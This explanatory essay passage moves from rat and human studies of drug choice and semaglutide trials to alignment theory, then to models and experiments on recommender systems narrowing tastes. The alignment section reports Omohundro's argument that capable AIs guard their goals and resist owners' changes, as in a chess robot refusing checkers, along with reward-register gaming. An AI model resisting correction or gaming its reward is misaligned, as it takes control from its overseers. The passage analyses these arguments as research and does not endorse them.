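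Living with other rats does not always reduce a rat's drug use. A review of social influences on drug use, *Friend of the Devil*, reports that rats living in groups took less cocaine when their cagemates had never had any. Other rats can also cause stress, and *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* reports that both isolation and defeat by another rat generally increase later drug use.

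### Paying people not to use drugs

People offered money sometimes behave much like the rats. Carl Hart, a psychologist at Columbia University, recruited regular crack cocaine users to stay on a hospital ward for several weeks. As John Tierney described in the *New York Times* in 2013, each participant smoked a dose in the morning and could choose several times later that day between another dose of the same size and $5, in cash or as a voucher. They usually chose more crack when the dose was large, but often took the $5 when the dose was small. When Hart raised the offer to $20, every participant took the money, and so did methamphetamine users in a similar experiment, even though they would not receive it until they left the hospital.

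These volunteers had regular meals and a bed, and they could later spend the money on drugs. But their choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that crack had become the only thing they responded to.

Contingency management uses the same principle as a treatment, by paying patients for meeting a goal such as a drug-free urine sample. In a well-known version that Stephen Higgins and colleagues developed in the early 1990s, the first clean sample earned a voucher worth $2.50, and each further clean sample in a row earned $1.25 more than the last. The eleventh was therefore worth $15, but a positive or missing sample reset the value of the next clean one to $2.50. A lapse cost more the longer the patient had stayed off the drug, which made abstinence easier to maintain.

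Paying patients to abstain works fairly well while the payments last. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (2021), a meta-analysis, found an effect of 0.70 standard deviations on abstinence from stimulants across 22 studies. About 76% of the patients who received payments did better than the average patient in the comparison groups. The effect on illicit opioid use was 0.58 standard deviations. The evidence for cannabis is much weaker. *Effectiveness and safety of psychosocial interventions* (2025) estimated that adding payments for abstinence to talking therapy raised the odds of continuous abstinence by 81%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 39% fall to more than a fivefold rise.

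Much less of the effect seems to remain once payment stops. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* (2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Ginley and colleagues, which found that the odds of abstinence up to a year after treatment were about 22% higher with contingency management than with other treatments. If 30% of patients were abstinent after another treatment, about 34% would be abstinent after contingency management.

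Individual trials also suggest that payment has some lasting effect. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes one in which 12 weeks of payments for cocaine abstinence still had an effect over an 18-month follow-up, with the best results in patients who also had cognitive behavioural therapy. In another, patients who received payments for 36 weeks had more cocaine-free samples in weeks 24 to 36 than patients whose payments had stopped after 12. However, *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* notes that shorter programmes tend to show larger effects, which may mean that the benefit fades even while payments continue.

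### Strengthening satiation

Contingency management adds a competing goal, whereas a newer group of drugs may strengthen satiation itself. After a meal, the gut releases GLP-1, a hormone that helps people feel full. Drugs such as semaglutide, prescribed for diabetes and obesity, mimic GLP-1 but act for much longer. Patients taking these drugs began to report losing interest in alcohol as well.

*GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) describes the first randomized trial, in which 127 patients took either exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, or a placebo for 26 weeks. Exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking overall, but it did in a subgroup of 30 patients with obesity. Klausen and colleagues, who had run that trial, therefore restricted their next one to people with obesity and used semaglutide.

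In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) gave 108 people weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks and offered all of them therapy. At the start, both groups drank heavily on about 17 days in 30, with heavy drinking defined as at least 60 grams of alcohol in a day for men or 48 for women. By the end, this had fallen to about 5 days with semaglutide and 9 with the placebo.

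Participants reported their own drinking, but a blood test supports the difference between the groups. Phosphatidylethanol, which forms in the blood after drinking, fell in the semaglutide group and did not change in the placebo group. The placebo group may therefore have exaggerated how much less they were drinking, but the blood results make it harder to dismiss semaglutide's benefit as wishful reporting.

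If semaglutide works through satiation, it should do more to make people stop sooner once they have started drinking than to keep them from starting. The trials fit this prediction fairly well. In the Klausen trial, semaglutide clearly reduced the number of drinks per drinking day, but the increase in alcohol-free days narrowly missed statistical significance. Hendershot and colleagues had given lower doses to 48 people who were not seeking treatment, in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025). According to *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* (2026), Hendershot's group also found fewer drinks per drinking day, but no significant fall in average drinks across all days, including sober ones.

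Schacht and colleagues reported the same pattern in July 2026, in a trial that assigned 50 people to take either semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, heavy drinking days were about 40% lower with semaglutide than with placebo. However, the drug did not achieve the trial's main goal, which was to reduce craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory. People reported less craving in daily life in this trial and the two others, so semaglutide may also weaken the urge to start drinking.

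The benefit could come from changes in reward, but it could also come from weight loss or aversion (*When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, 2026). Aversion is plausible, since 57% of the semaglutide group in the Klausen trial felt nauseous, against 7% of the placebo group. But the nausea was mostly temporary, and the fall in drinking lasted. People on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more, which might mean that the drug reduced their appetite for calories. The tablet trial counts against that explanation. According to AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026), the two groups did not differ significantly in weight change, and semaglutide also reduced cannabis use among participants who used it.

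Smoking is a useful comparison because cigarettes contain no calories. Klausen and colleagues found no effect on smoking, but only 31 participants smoked, and other trials have had mixed results. *GLP-1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* (2026) reports that trials with other addictive drugs are still under way. In the tablet trial, people on the placebo were more likely to guess their treatment correctly, which could have affected how much drinking they reported.

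A stronger sense of satiation does not necessarily broaden someone's life. In the Klausen trial, participants on semaglutide rated their general and psychological health somewhat higher, but not their overall quality of life. The trial measured how much less they drank but not whether they took up anything else. It also collected no data on drinking after the injections stopped, so it could not show whether the benefit lasts without the drug.

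### Who keeps choosing the drug

A minority keep choosing the drug even when they have a good alternative. Cantin and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of rats did so, even after the heaviest cocaine use. Augier and colleagues found in *A molecular mechanism for choosing alcohol over an alternative reward* (2018) that about 15% of rats kept choosing alcohol over a sweet drink. Among the Vietnam veterans who had been addicted, 12% became addicted again. These figures come from different species, drugs and measures, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

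It's less clear whether drug use creates this minority or reveals it. None of Lenoir's 11 heavy users preferred cocaine, but with a group that small, the true share could be as high as 24%. Augier and colleagues found that a gene called GAT-3 was less active in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, in rats that chose alcohol. When they reduced its activity in rats that had preferred the sweet drink, those rats began to choose alcohol too. A difference in the brain can therefore determine which option a rat chooses, even in the same surroundings. That difference may have existed before the rats first tasted alcohol.

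Studies of relapse have the same difficulty. *Predictors of Relapse after Inpatient Opioid Detoxification during 1-Year Follow-Up* followed 466 men and found that those who had used opioids for longer, or who still felt cravings when they left hospital, were more likely to relapse. Longer use may have made men more vulnerable to relapse, or those who were already more vulnerable may have used opioids for longer.

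For most of the rats and many of the people in these studies, surroundings seem to explain more of why their choices narrowed than permanent damage does. Drug use can still leave a lasting vulnerability, especially in a minority, and payments have a limited effect after they stop, which suggests that a good alternative often has to remain available. But the rats that had learned to prefer cocaine when the other lever gave nothing switched within days of getting saccharin, so even a stable preference can depend heavily on what else is available.

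## Alignment theory, 2008 to 2021: whether an agent's values depend on its constraints

A rat that gives up cocaine once it can have saccharin has changed what it does, but not necessarily what it cares about. Some alignment theorists have considered the stronger possibility that an agent's surroundings can supply part of what it cares about. Eli Tyre, an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, from 2016 to 2021, described this idea in a short comment on the forum LessWrong. The comment looks back on the early COVID-19 pandemic and probably dates from 2020 or 2021.

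Tyre suggests that some of an agent's values may lie in its interaction with whatever it is struggling against. If so, an agent that wins the struggle can lose part of what it valued. His first example is a generative adversarial network, a pair of AI models that train against each other. The generator makes images, such as faces, and is rewarded for fooling the discriminator, which tries to tell them from real photographs. While the two are evenly matched, the generator has to make convincing faces. If it becomes much stronger, it can fool the discriminator with bad images. The generator then does better than ever by its own measure, but one could also say that the goal was always good images, and that half of that goal was in the discriminator.

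Tyre's second example draws on the writer Sebastian Junger, who argues that people put the group first when life is dangerous and themselves first when it is comfortable. For most of history, circumstances kept switching people between the two. Modern societies have removed most of the danger, so people mostly look after their own interests, even though being needed by a group makes them happy. Tyre noticed the switch in himself early in the pandemic, when he felt less like an individual and more like a node in a network, passing on useful information. On this view, part of what people valued came from struggling together against scarcity, even though they had every reason to want it to end.

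This is thin evidence, and it has a simpler explanation. People may value community as much as ever but find it hard to create alone, since a street party needs neighbours who turn up. In that case their values haven't narrowed, even though they have lost company. Tyre doesn't think the loss is inevitable, and expects that it's possible in principle to find conditions that support community without people having to die.

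He also writes that placing values partly outside the agent seems "a little stupid" to him. One problem is how far outside the agent to look for its values. Evolution shaped human tastes by favouring whatever helped people reproduce, so if an agent's values lie partly in the process that shaped it, having as many descendants as possible might count as a human value. Yet people eat sugar because it tastes good, and those who use contraception don't usually feel that they are betraying their own goals.

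Tyre thinks rejecting the idea also creates a problem. If people's values lie entirely in their heads, perhaps they value only pleasure, and friendship and achievement are only the ways their brains let them get it. They should then welcome wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward system directly, as Olds's rats did by pressing levers.

This second worry seems avoidable, because a goal in someone's head can still be about the world outside it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar point about machines in a March 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot might record its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number without playing chess, but a false count doesn't help if its goal is to win games. Similarly, someone who cares about their friends can refuse a pill that would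 only make them feel loved. The generator has no such goal, because its training rewarded good images only as a way of fooling the discriminator.

### What happens to anything an objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what happens in a simple model when an agent's objective covers only some of what matters. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot changes the world on the person's behalf. The model makes these assumptions:

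- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to reduce some attributes to increase others.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot pursues a proxy, an objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- It keeps going until the proxy can rise no further.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

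This outcome may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the robot will eventually take the person below any given level of well-being if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. This often happens when the person has diminishing returns, because each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less while each further loss of an ignored one may hurt more.

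The harm can be hard to see coming. One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and limited resources cap the sum of their squares at 100. The system pursues a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, if that is their minimum. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the proxy would miss the turning point. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulations, true value also rose before it fell, whichever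 two attributes they put in the proxy.

### A budget of ten

A smaller example helps compare this result with Tyre's argument. Suppose an agent has 10 units to divide between a and b, and the true value of the split is √a + √b. The square roots represent satiation, since each extra unit of a or b adds less value than the last. The environment may also force the agent to spend at least 4 units on b.

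| What the agent pursues | Constraint | Spending on a and b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| √a only | b at least 4 | 6 and 4 | 4.45 |
| √a only | none | 10 and 0 | 3.16 |
| √a + √b | b at least 4 | 5 and 5 | 4.47 |
| √a + √b | none | 5 and 5 | 4.47 |

The agent that pursues only √a does almost as well as possible while the constraint lasts but loses 29% of the true value once it is removed, while the agent that values both loses nothing. Removing a constraint therefore does harm when the breadth of the agent's behavior came from the constraint rather than from its objective. In Tyre's first example, the discriminator acts as the constraint.

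While the constraint holds, the two agents are hard to tell apart. One spends 60% on a and the other 50%, so the effective number of options in their spending is 1.96 for the first and 2 for the second. Their values differ much more, since one agent cares about a single thing and the other about two. An observer who never saw the constraint lifted could easily conclude that both have broad values.

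Satiation doesn't help the first agent, because it has nothing else it wants to spend the money on. A modest interest in b makes a large difference. An agent that gives √b half as much weight as √a spends 2 units on b without being forced to, and reaches 4.24. With a tenth of the weight, it spends only about 0.1 on b and reaches 3.46.

A small error in what an agent values can be disastrous if the reward doesn't satiate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate step to reach its real goal. The designers mistakenly give the agent a small reward for being at that step, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, and the step gives 5 for every moment the agent stays there. If the agent needs 1,000 moments after reaching the goal to get another chance at it, pursuing the goal yields only about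 0.1 per moment, so the agent does better by staying at the step forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two ways to prevent the harm. The first is to make the robot leave every ignored attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the counted attributes as the person does. This works like the rule that b must be at least 4, but it's hard to apply when nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone.

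The other remedy is correction, in which the person checks the world at regular intervals and gives the robot a new proxy based on whatever matters most at that point. If the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond, this guarantees improvement at least until the most important attributes matter equally. If the robot also leaves ignored attributes alone between checks, a suitable choice of proxies leads to the best possible state. But the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective.

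### From one shift to a runaway

None of this is preference amplification yet. The agent that pursues only √a never changes its goal, and spending the money repeatedly doesn't strengthen its preference for a. When the constraint is removed, its spending shifts once, from 6 and 4 to 10 and 0, and stays there. It would return to 6 and 4 if the constraint were restored.

An agent's values can run away only if its spending changes them. Suppose a different agent starts with a weight of 60% on √a and 40% on √b, and after each round its weights shift to match its latest spending. To get the most from its budget, it would spend in proportion to the squares of the weights, putting 69% into a. The constraint limits spending on a to 60%, so the weights stay the same. Without the constraint, a's share rises from 60% to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds.

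Here the constraint kept both the agent's values and its choices broad. This version of Tyre's idea is more worrying because bringing the constraint back after four rounds would restore the old spending but not immediately the old values. The agent would have to spend 4 units on b, which it no longer cared about, although under this rule its weights would then return to 60 and 40. The rule is an assumption. Tyre offers no evidence that people's values follow their circumstances so closely, and the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model keeps whatever objective its designer gives it.

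### Would a capable agent protect its values?

An agent that could foresee this would have a good reason to stop it. Judged by its original weights of 60 and 40, spending 69% on a gives the best result for one round. If it spends 60% instead, it loses only about 0.5% of that value and keeps its weights where they are. If it lets them drift, it eventually spends everything on a and loses about 17%. An agent that cares about the long run would accept the smaller loss and could, in effect, impose the old constraint on itself.

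The strongest reply to the worry about lost constraints comes from Omohundro (2007), whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will try to protect its utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, because it judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. An agent that loves books has reason to prevent a change that would make it want to burn them, since it would then destroy what it currently values. By the same argument, an agent with ten values has reason to keep all ten.

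In his lecture, Omohundro mentions an exception. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. He thinks this unlikely, but it would directly narrow the agent's values. An agent that had always had plenty of b might delete its concern for b, and then have no reason to seek it if the supply stopped. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds cases in which an agent is too weak to refuse new goals. A poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might accept new goals to avoid destruction.

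The argument also assumes that the agent has a definite utility function to protect. Omohundro expects one because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles, paying for each trip and never being better off. A self-improving AI would therefore have reason to remove such inconsistencies. Not everyone accepts this step, and in June 2021 Tyre himself wrote that he was no longer sure he believed arguments of this kind.

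The main difficulty is with agents whose values are still forming. In the example, the agent knows how its spending will change its weights, and it controls its spending. An AI model in training may have neither that knowledge nor that control. An outside process repeatedly adjusts it to raise its score, and early in training the model may not understand that this is happening or have any settled goals to defend. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training pushes agents towards a single unified goal, but accepts that they probably go through a stage of value formation first. Researchers only began directly testing whether language models' values drift in closed loops in 2025.

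Even a very capable agent might fail to keep its values when it wants to. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues that a highly capable mind keeps gaining knowledge, that this involves deep changes to how it works, and that nothing in the mind survives those changes unless it has to. If this is right, an agent that wants to keep its values would also need to know how to preserve them through each change.

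An agent that learns to protect its values therefore has a reason to keep them broad if they are still broad, but to resist anyone who tries to broaden them again if training has already narrowed them. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose owners want it to play checkers as well. It would resist, because every game of checkers would take time away from chess.

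## Recommender systems, 2011 to 2022: models of preference amplification

The last example only assumed that the agent's values followed its spending. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, articles or products each user sees, led researchers to ask whether people's tastes similarly follow their choices. A recommender learns from users' clicks, but users can only click on what it shows them.

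In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser, then board president of the campaigning group MoveOn, gave this worry its popular name. He used "filter bubble" for the separate universe of information that personalization creates for each person. Google had begun to personalize everyone's search results in December 2009, using 57 signals such as location and earlier searches. During the BP oil spill of 2010, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One friend's first page of results had links about the spill, while the other's had nothing about it except an advertisement from BP. Pariser's conservative friends had also vanished from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked on their links less often than on his progressive friends' links.

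These anecdotes show that personalization affects what people see, but not that it narrows their interests. Pariser's argument conflates two loops. In the first, described in a passage that Ben East Books' *Blogging in the Filter Bubble* (2020) quotes, clicking on a link signals an interest, so the user sees more articles on that topic. The system then learns from clicks that it partly caused. In the second, the user changes too. As *the uncanny valley of personalization* (2014) summarizes this part of the book, things people see every day come to matter more to them, and they may grow to match a website's limited picture of them. The first loop may fill someone's feed with cakes after they look up a recipe for a sister's wedding, but only the second would make them care about baking.

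Facebook researchers argued in 2015 that users' own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to limit their exposure to opposing views. Zeynep Tufekci objected that personal choice compounds the algorithm's filtering and doesn't excuse it, a view endorsed in an interview published by Fast Forward Labs (2016). Her objection is fair because past clicks feed the ranking, but that also makes it hard to say how much choice and ranking each contribute. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) break the process into what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*. Studies have found evidence for each link in this loop, but the effects tend to be small or to depend on context. Small effects could still compound over thousands of rounds, and several groups built mathematical models to find out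 when they would.

### When only the system's picture changes

The first loop can make users appear to change when they haven't. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated it in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, using about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films to every user. The simulated users picked from their lists, favouring films near the top, and the algorithm then learned from the record with those picks added.

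All three algorithms in the study shifted their recommendations towards popular films. The system's record of which genres each user watched moved steadily away from its starting point, and the records of men and women became more alike. Women had supplied only about a quarter of the ratings, and their records moved further than men's.

Mansoury and colleagues caution that these changes were in the system's representation of its users, not in what the users liked. The simulation had no rule for changing users' tastes, so it could not have shown such a change. A man who loves westerns but accepts whatever is at the top of his list will build up a record full of popular comedies, and the system may then stop offering him westerns. He is worse off, but showing him a few westerns could correct his record. Doing so would help much less if he had stopped caring about westerns.

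### Interest that grows with exposure

Modeling the second loop requires a rule for how exposure changes a user. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in each item by a number, positive for liking and negative for disliking, with no upper or lower limit. They call the user's interests degenerate if they eventually move arbitrarily far from where they began. In weak degeneracy, the interests may return toward their starting point between these departures, while in strong degeneracy their distance from it eventually exceeds any given limit and stays above it.

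In the simplest version of the model, each showing of an item changes the user's interest in it as follows:

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

The sign of k determines whether exposure feeds on itself. In both cases below, b is set so that an interest of exactly 2 would stay at 2:

| k | Starting interest | After three showings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.4 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
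| −0.5 | 1 | 1.9 |

When k is positive, a mild liking grows into an obsession, but a slightly weaker one turns into an aversion. When k is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at 2 whatever its starting value.

Real users are less predictable, so Jiang and colleagues also proved results for interests that change partly by chance. Weak degeneracy requires only that when an interest is above some level, the next showing always has some chance of raising it, and when it is below that level, some chance of lowering it. Even an interest with a strong restoring force can meet this condition, because a long enough run of chance steps in one direction will eventually carry it any distance. Strong degeneracy is much closer to a runaway. It also requires that each step be limited in size and that, once an interest is extreme enough, the average step make it more extreme by at least some fixed amount.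 The runaway result depends on this last assumption. Jiang and colleagues do not test it on real users, and they note that nobody can observe interests directly.

If interests do behave this way, a recommender can affect how fast they change by choosing what to show repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. With four of the five recommenders they tried, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks. For about half of the items, a click lowered the user's interest, as boredom would, but this didn't keep the user's interests broad because the recommenders settled on items the user never tired of.

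The fifth recommender chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but far more slowly. Drift was faster with recommenders that sometimes explored items they had little data on, and fastest with the two that had perfect information about the user. Adding a little random noise to one of these two sped up the drift, because it led the recommender to items that reinforced themselves more quickly than the ones it had been choosing. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

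New items can stop the drift, but only if they arrive at a steady or increasing rate. If the supply slows too much, the system has to repeat some item endlessly. The new items also have to reach the user. When Jiang and colleagues added items at a steady rate, the drift stopped under the random and exploring recommenders but continued under the two with perfect knowledge.

### A user who always exceeds the prediction

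Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that this model gives little detail about how a recommender chooses items and treats items as unrelated. Real systems assume that someone who likes one thriller will probably like another. In their own model, the system describes each item by a list of features and each user by a list of weights, one for each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. A score of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%. After each response, the system adjusts the weights to improve its predictions.

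The runaway result comes from the assumption that a user likes an item slightly more than the system predicts when its score is positive, and slightly less when its score is negative. Facebook, where most of the researchers worked, describes this in its summary of the study as a "slight inclination" to reinforce one's opinion. The gap between the user's opinion and the prediction shrinks as opinions become stronger, but it never reverses.

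If the system expects a fairly impressionable user to like an item 73% of the time, the true figure under this rule is 85%. If the system then raises its prediction to 85%, the true figure becomes 86%, and if it raises its prediction to 86%, the true figure becomes 87%. Learning never eliminates the error here or in Redish's model of addiction, but here the error keeps shrinking, whereas in Redish's model it has a fixed minimum.

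Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items are varied enough, a user's preferences stay fixed only if the user has none. Otherwise, the user's preference weights grow in overall size every round. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every score moves further from zero each round, up for liked items and down for disliked ones. The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens. In simulations with artificial data and real film and song ratings, the predicted chance of liking an item moved towards 100% for liked items and towards zero for the rest.

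The system chooses what to show partly at random, and a setting controls how strongly it favours high scores. If two items score 2 and 1, the system shows the higher-scoring item 62% of the time at one of the more random settings in the study, and 88% at the least random. The effective number of options is about 1.9 at the first setting and 1.4 at the second. If amplification doubles both scores, the shares rise to 73% and 98%, and the effective numbers fall to 1.8 and 1.1. Randomness keeps recommendations broader at any given moment, but its effect gradually fades as scores grow.

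It is less clear that randomness protects the user's tastes. The proof holds no matter how random the system is. More randomness slowed the growth of the user's weights in simulations with real ratings but sped it up in those with artificial data. Updating the system's model of the user more slowly also kept the recommendations varied.

The model used by Kalimeris and colleagues defines a user's true liking as the system's prediction plus a small gap, so it can't represent the problem that Mansoury and colleagues describe. If someone buys a dinosaur present for a nephew and the system predicts an interest in dinosaurs, then in this model the buyer really is interested in dinosaurs. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's predictions become more extreme, and the user's tastes follow only because the model ties them to those predictions.

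### Tastes that move towards what the system shows

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model the user's taste separately from the system's estimate of it. They represent the taste by a list of numbers, p, and each item by another list, q. Both have length 1, meaning that the squares of the numbers add up to 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives p·q, which measures how much the user likes the item. After the user sees it, the taste becomes

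p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

where η is the user's sensitivity. Suppose the first number stands for comedy and the second for documentaries, and a viewer with taste (0.8, 0.6) and a sensitivity of 0.5 watches a pure comedy, (1, 0). The viewer's liking for it is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the first number and gives (1.2, 0.6). Rescaling turns this into (0.89, 0.45). After a second comedy the taste is (0.95, 0.32), and after ten it is about (1.00, 0.01).

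After ten documentaries, the same viewer would end up caring about almost nothing else. The system's choices can therefore matter more than the viewer's initial favorite. A recommender optimized for high ratings needs to learn little about its users, since it can find anything they mildly like and keep showing it. Dean and Morgenstern also point out that users with different tastes can all converge on the same item. They call this mode collapse, although here it affects people's tastes rather than a model's outputs.

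The result depends on assuming that each viewing of something the user likes strengthens the liking, and that nothing weakens it again. Any sensitivity above zero is enough if the system keeps showing the same item, so there is no threshold like the one in the urn model.

A recommender can hold the viewer's taste still by choosing at random from a suitable mixture. For example, it could toss a coin between the pure comedy and a documentary with some jokes, (0.28, 0.96), which our viewer likes equally, at 0.8. Each film pulls the taste towards itself, but if the taste drifts to either side, the average pull brings it back towards (0.8, 0.6). A coin toss between a pure comedy and a pure documentary doesn't work as well, because although it favours neither side on average, nothing restores the balance after a chance run of comedies. Always showing the available film closest to the viewer's taste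 also fails, unless it matches that taste exactly.

Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee has demanding conditions. The recommender has to know the user's original taste and have a rich enough set of items. The user's sensitivity to recommendations also has to fade, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recommendations so far. If sensitivity stays constant, every new recommendation moves the user's taste a little, so it never fully settles.

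### Boredom and other opposing forces

Boredom is a form of satiation, and losing it would remove a restoring force. Pariser presented its absence as part of the appeal of a perfectly personalized world, writing, "We're never bored." Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people who get highly personalized recommendations soon tire of seeing similar things. They describe boredom as a negative feedback loop, the opposite of the one in their model, and leave it out. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, seeing a liked item adds less and less to an already strong liking but never weakens it. The simplest version of Jiang and colleagues' model can represent boredom with a negative k, which makes the interest settle down.

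How much boredom broadens someone's tastes depends on what they are bored with. A viewer who tires of one crime series may switch to a cookery programme, but may also choose another crime series and stay within the same genre. Boredom also wears off, so a recommender that rotated a few favourites at the right intervals could keep them fresh and keep the viewer within a narrow range for longer. Some researchers have designed recommenders to reduce the effects of boredom. Such a system could either widen what people watch or add just enough variety to stop them leaving.

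People may also have an inherent taste that recommendations cannot change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) includes one in a model of users who drift towards whatever they choose. Each new taste is a weighted mixture of the current taste, the item just chosen and the inherent taste. With the weights from the paper's main experiments, a user who chose the same harmless item every time would move about 77% of the way towards it and stop. Chee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a taste can settle at only one point. Adding a pull back towards an inherent taste therefore turns the runaway into a limited shift, but the inherent taste is an assumption, just as leaving it out was in the earlier models.

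Designers can also build opposing forces into the recommender. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, require the overall mix of items a user consumes to have a minimum entropy. A minimum of 3, for example, means an effective number of at least 20 items. Their method works only if every item keeps some appeal however the user's tastes change. They argue that the rule can also help the recommender, because it is hard to draw users out of some narrow habits.

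Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, instead keep the recommender within a "trust region", a range of acceptable changes in users' preferences. They show that this can avoid manipulating users while still engaging them. The trust region works like an anchor, so it protects whatever tastes users start with, including narrow ones. An entropy rule would push users with narrow tastes to consume more widely, even if they were already happy.

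## Recommender systems, 2020 to 2026: what field experiments found

In these models, whether a recommender narrows people's tastes depends largely on what the modeller assumes about users. Experiments on real platforms need fewer assumptions. The platform randomly splits users into groups that get different recommendations, so any later difference between the groups, beyond chance, must come from the recommendations.

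Arguments about filter bubbles often run together three outcomes that such an experiment might measure:

- Range is how many different kinds of thing one person watches, reads or buys.
- Concentration is how much of everyone's consumption goes to a few popular items.
- Attitudes include opinions on gun control, for example, or feelings about people who vote for the other party.

Range and concentration both describe people's choices. Attitudes are closer to values, although an opinion on the minimum wage still differs from what a person ultimately cares about.

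Each person's range can widen while the group's consumption becomes more concentrated. Suppose four friends each listen to only one podcast, and no two choose the same one. A recommender then persuades all four to split their time equally between the same two shows. Each friend's effective number of podcasts rises from 1 to 2, while the group's falls from 4 to 2. This change would reassure someone worried about narrow individuals but not someone worried about a uniform culture.

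### One person's range

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, a row of ten podcasts appeared near the top of their home screens. In one group, a model chose the ten for each person, based mostly on the music they had listened to. Each person in the other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

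Personalization raised the number of podcasts people played by 29%. It also seems to have narrowed what each person played. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower with personalized recommendations, roughly a fall from 1.9 effective categories to 1.7. Listeners also became less like one another, by about 6% on the researchers' measure.

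Comparing only people who played a podcast could mislead, because 36% more people tried one when recommendations were personalized, and many of these newcomers may have tried just one. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either set of recommendations, and found a similar drop. Some of the drop may still come from how Spotify labels podcasts. A show can have several category tags, so a listener who switches to shows with a single tag appears to have narrowed their listening.

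Listening narrowed most in what people played from the home screen, where entropy was 17.7% lower. Entropy was also 3.3% lower in the rest of the app, which the experiment had not changed, so the recommendations may have affected what people looked for on their own. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks ended, and some disappeared. Spotify gave everyone the personalized row in late May, which would have made the groups more alike anyway, but the speed of the change suggests that two weeks of narrower listening did not form a lasting habit.

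Spotify chose each person's ten podcasts beforehand and never updated them, and the row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so the experiment had no feedback loop. The study therefore shows a one-time drop in range when recommendations become personal, but not whether range would keep falling if the system learned from each play.

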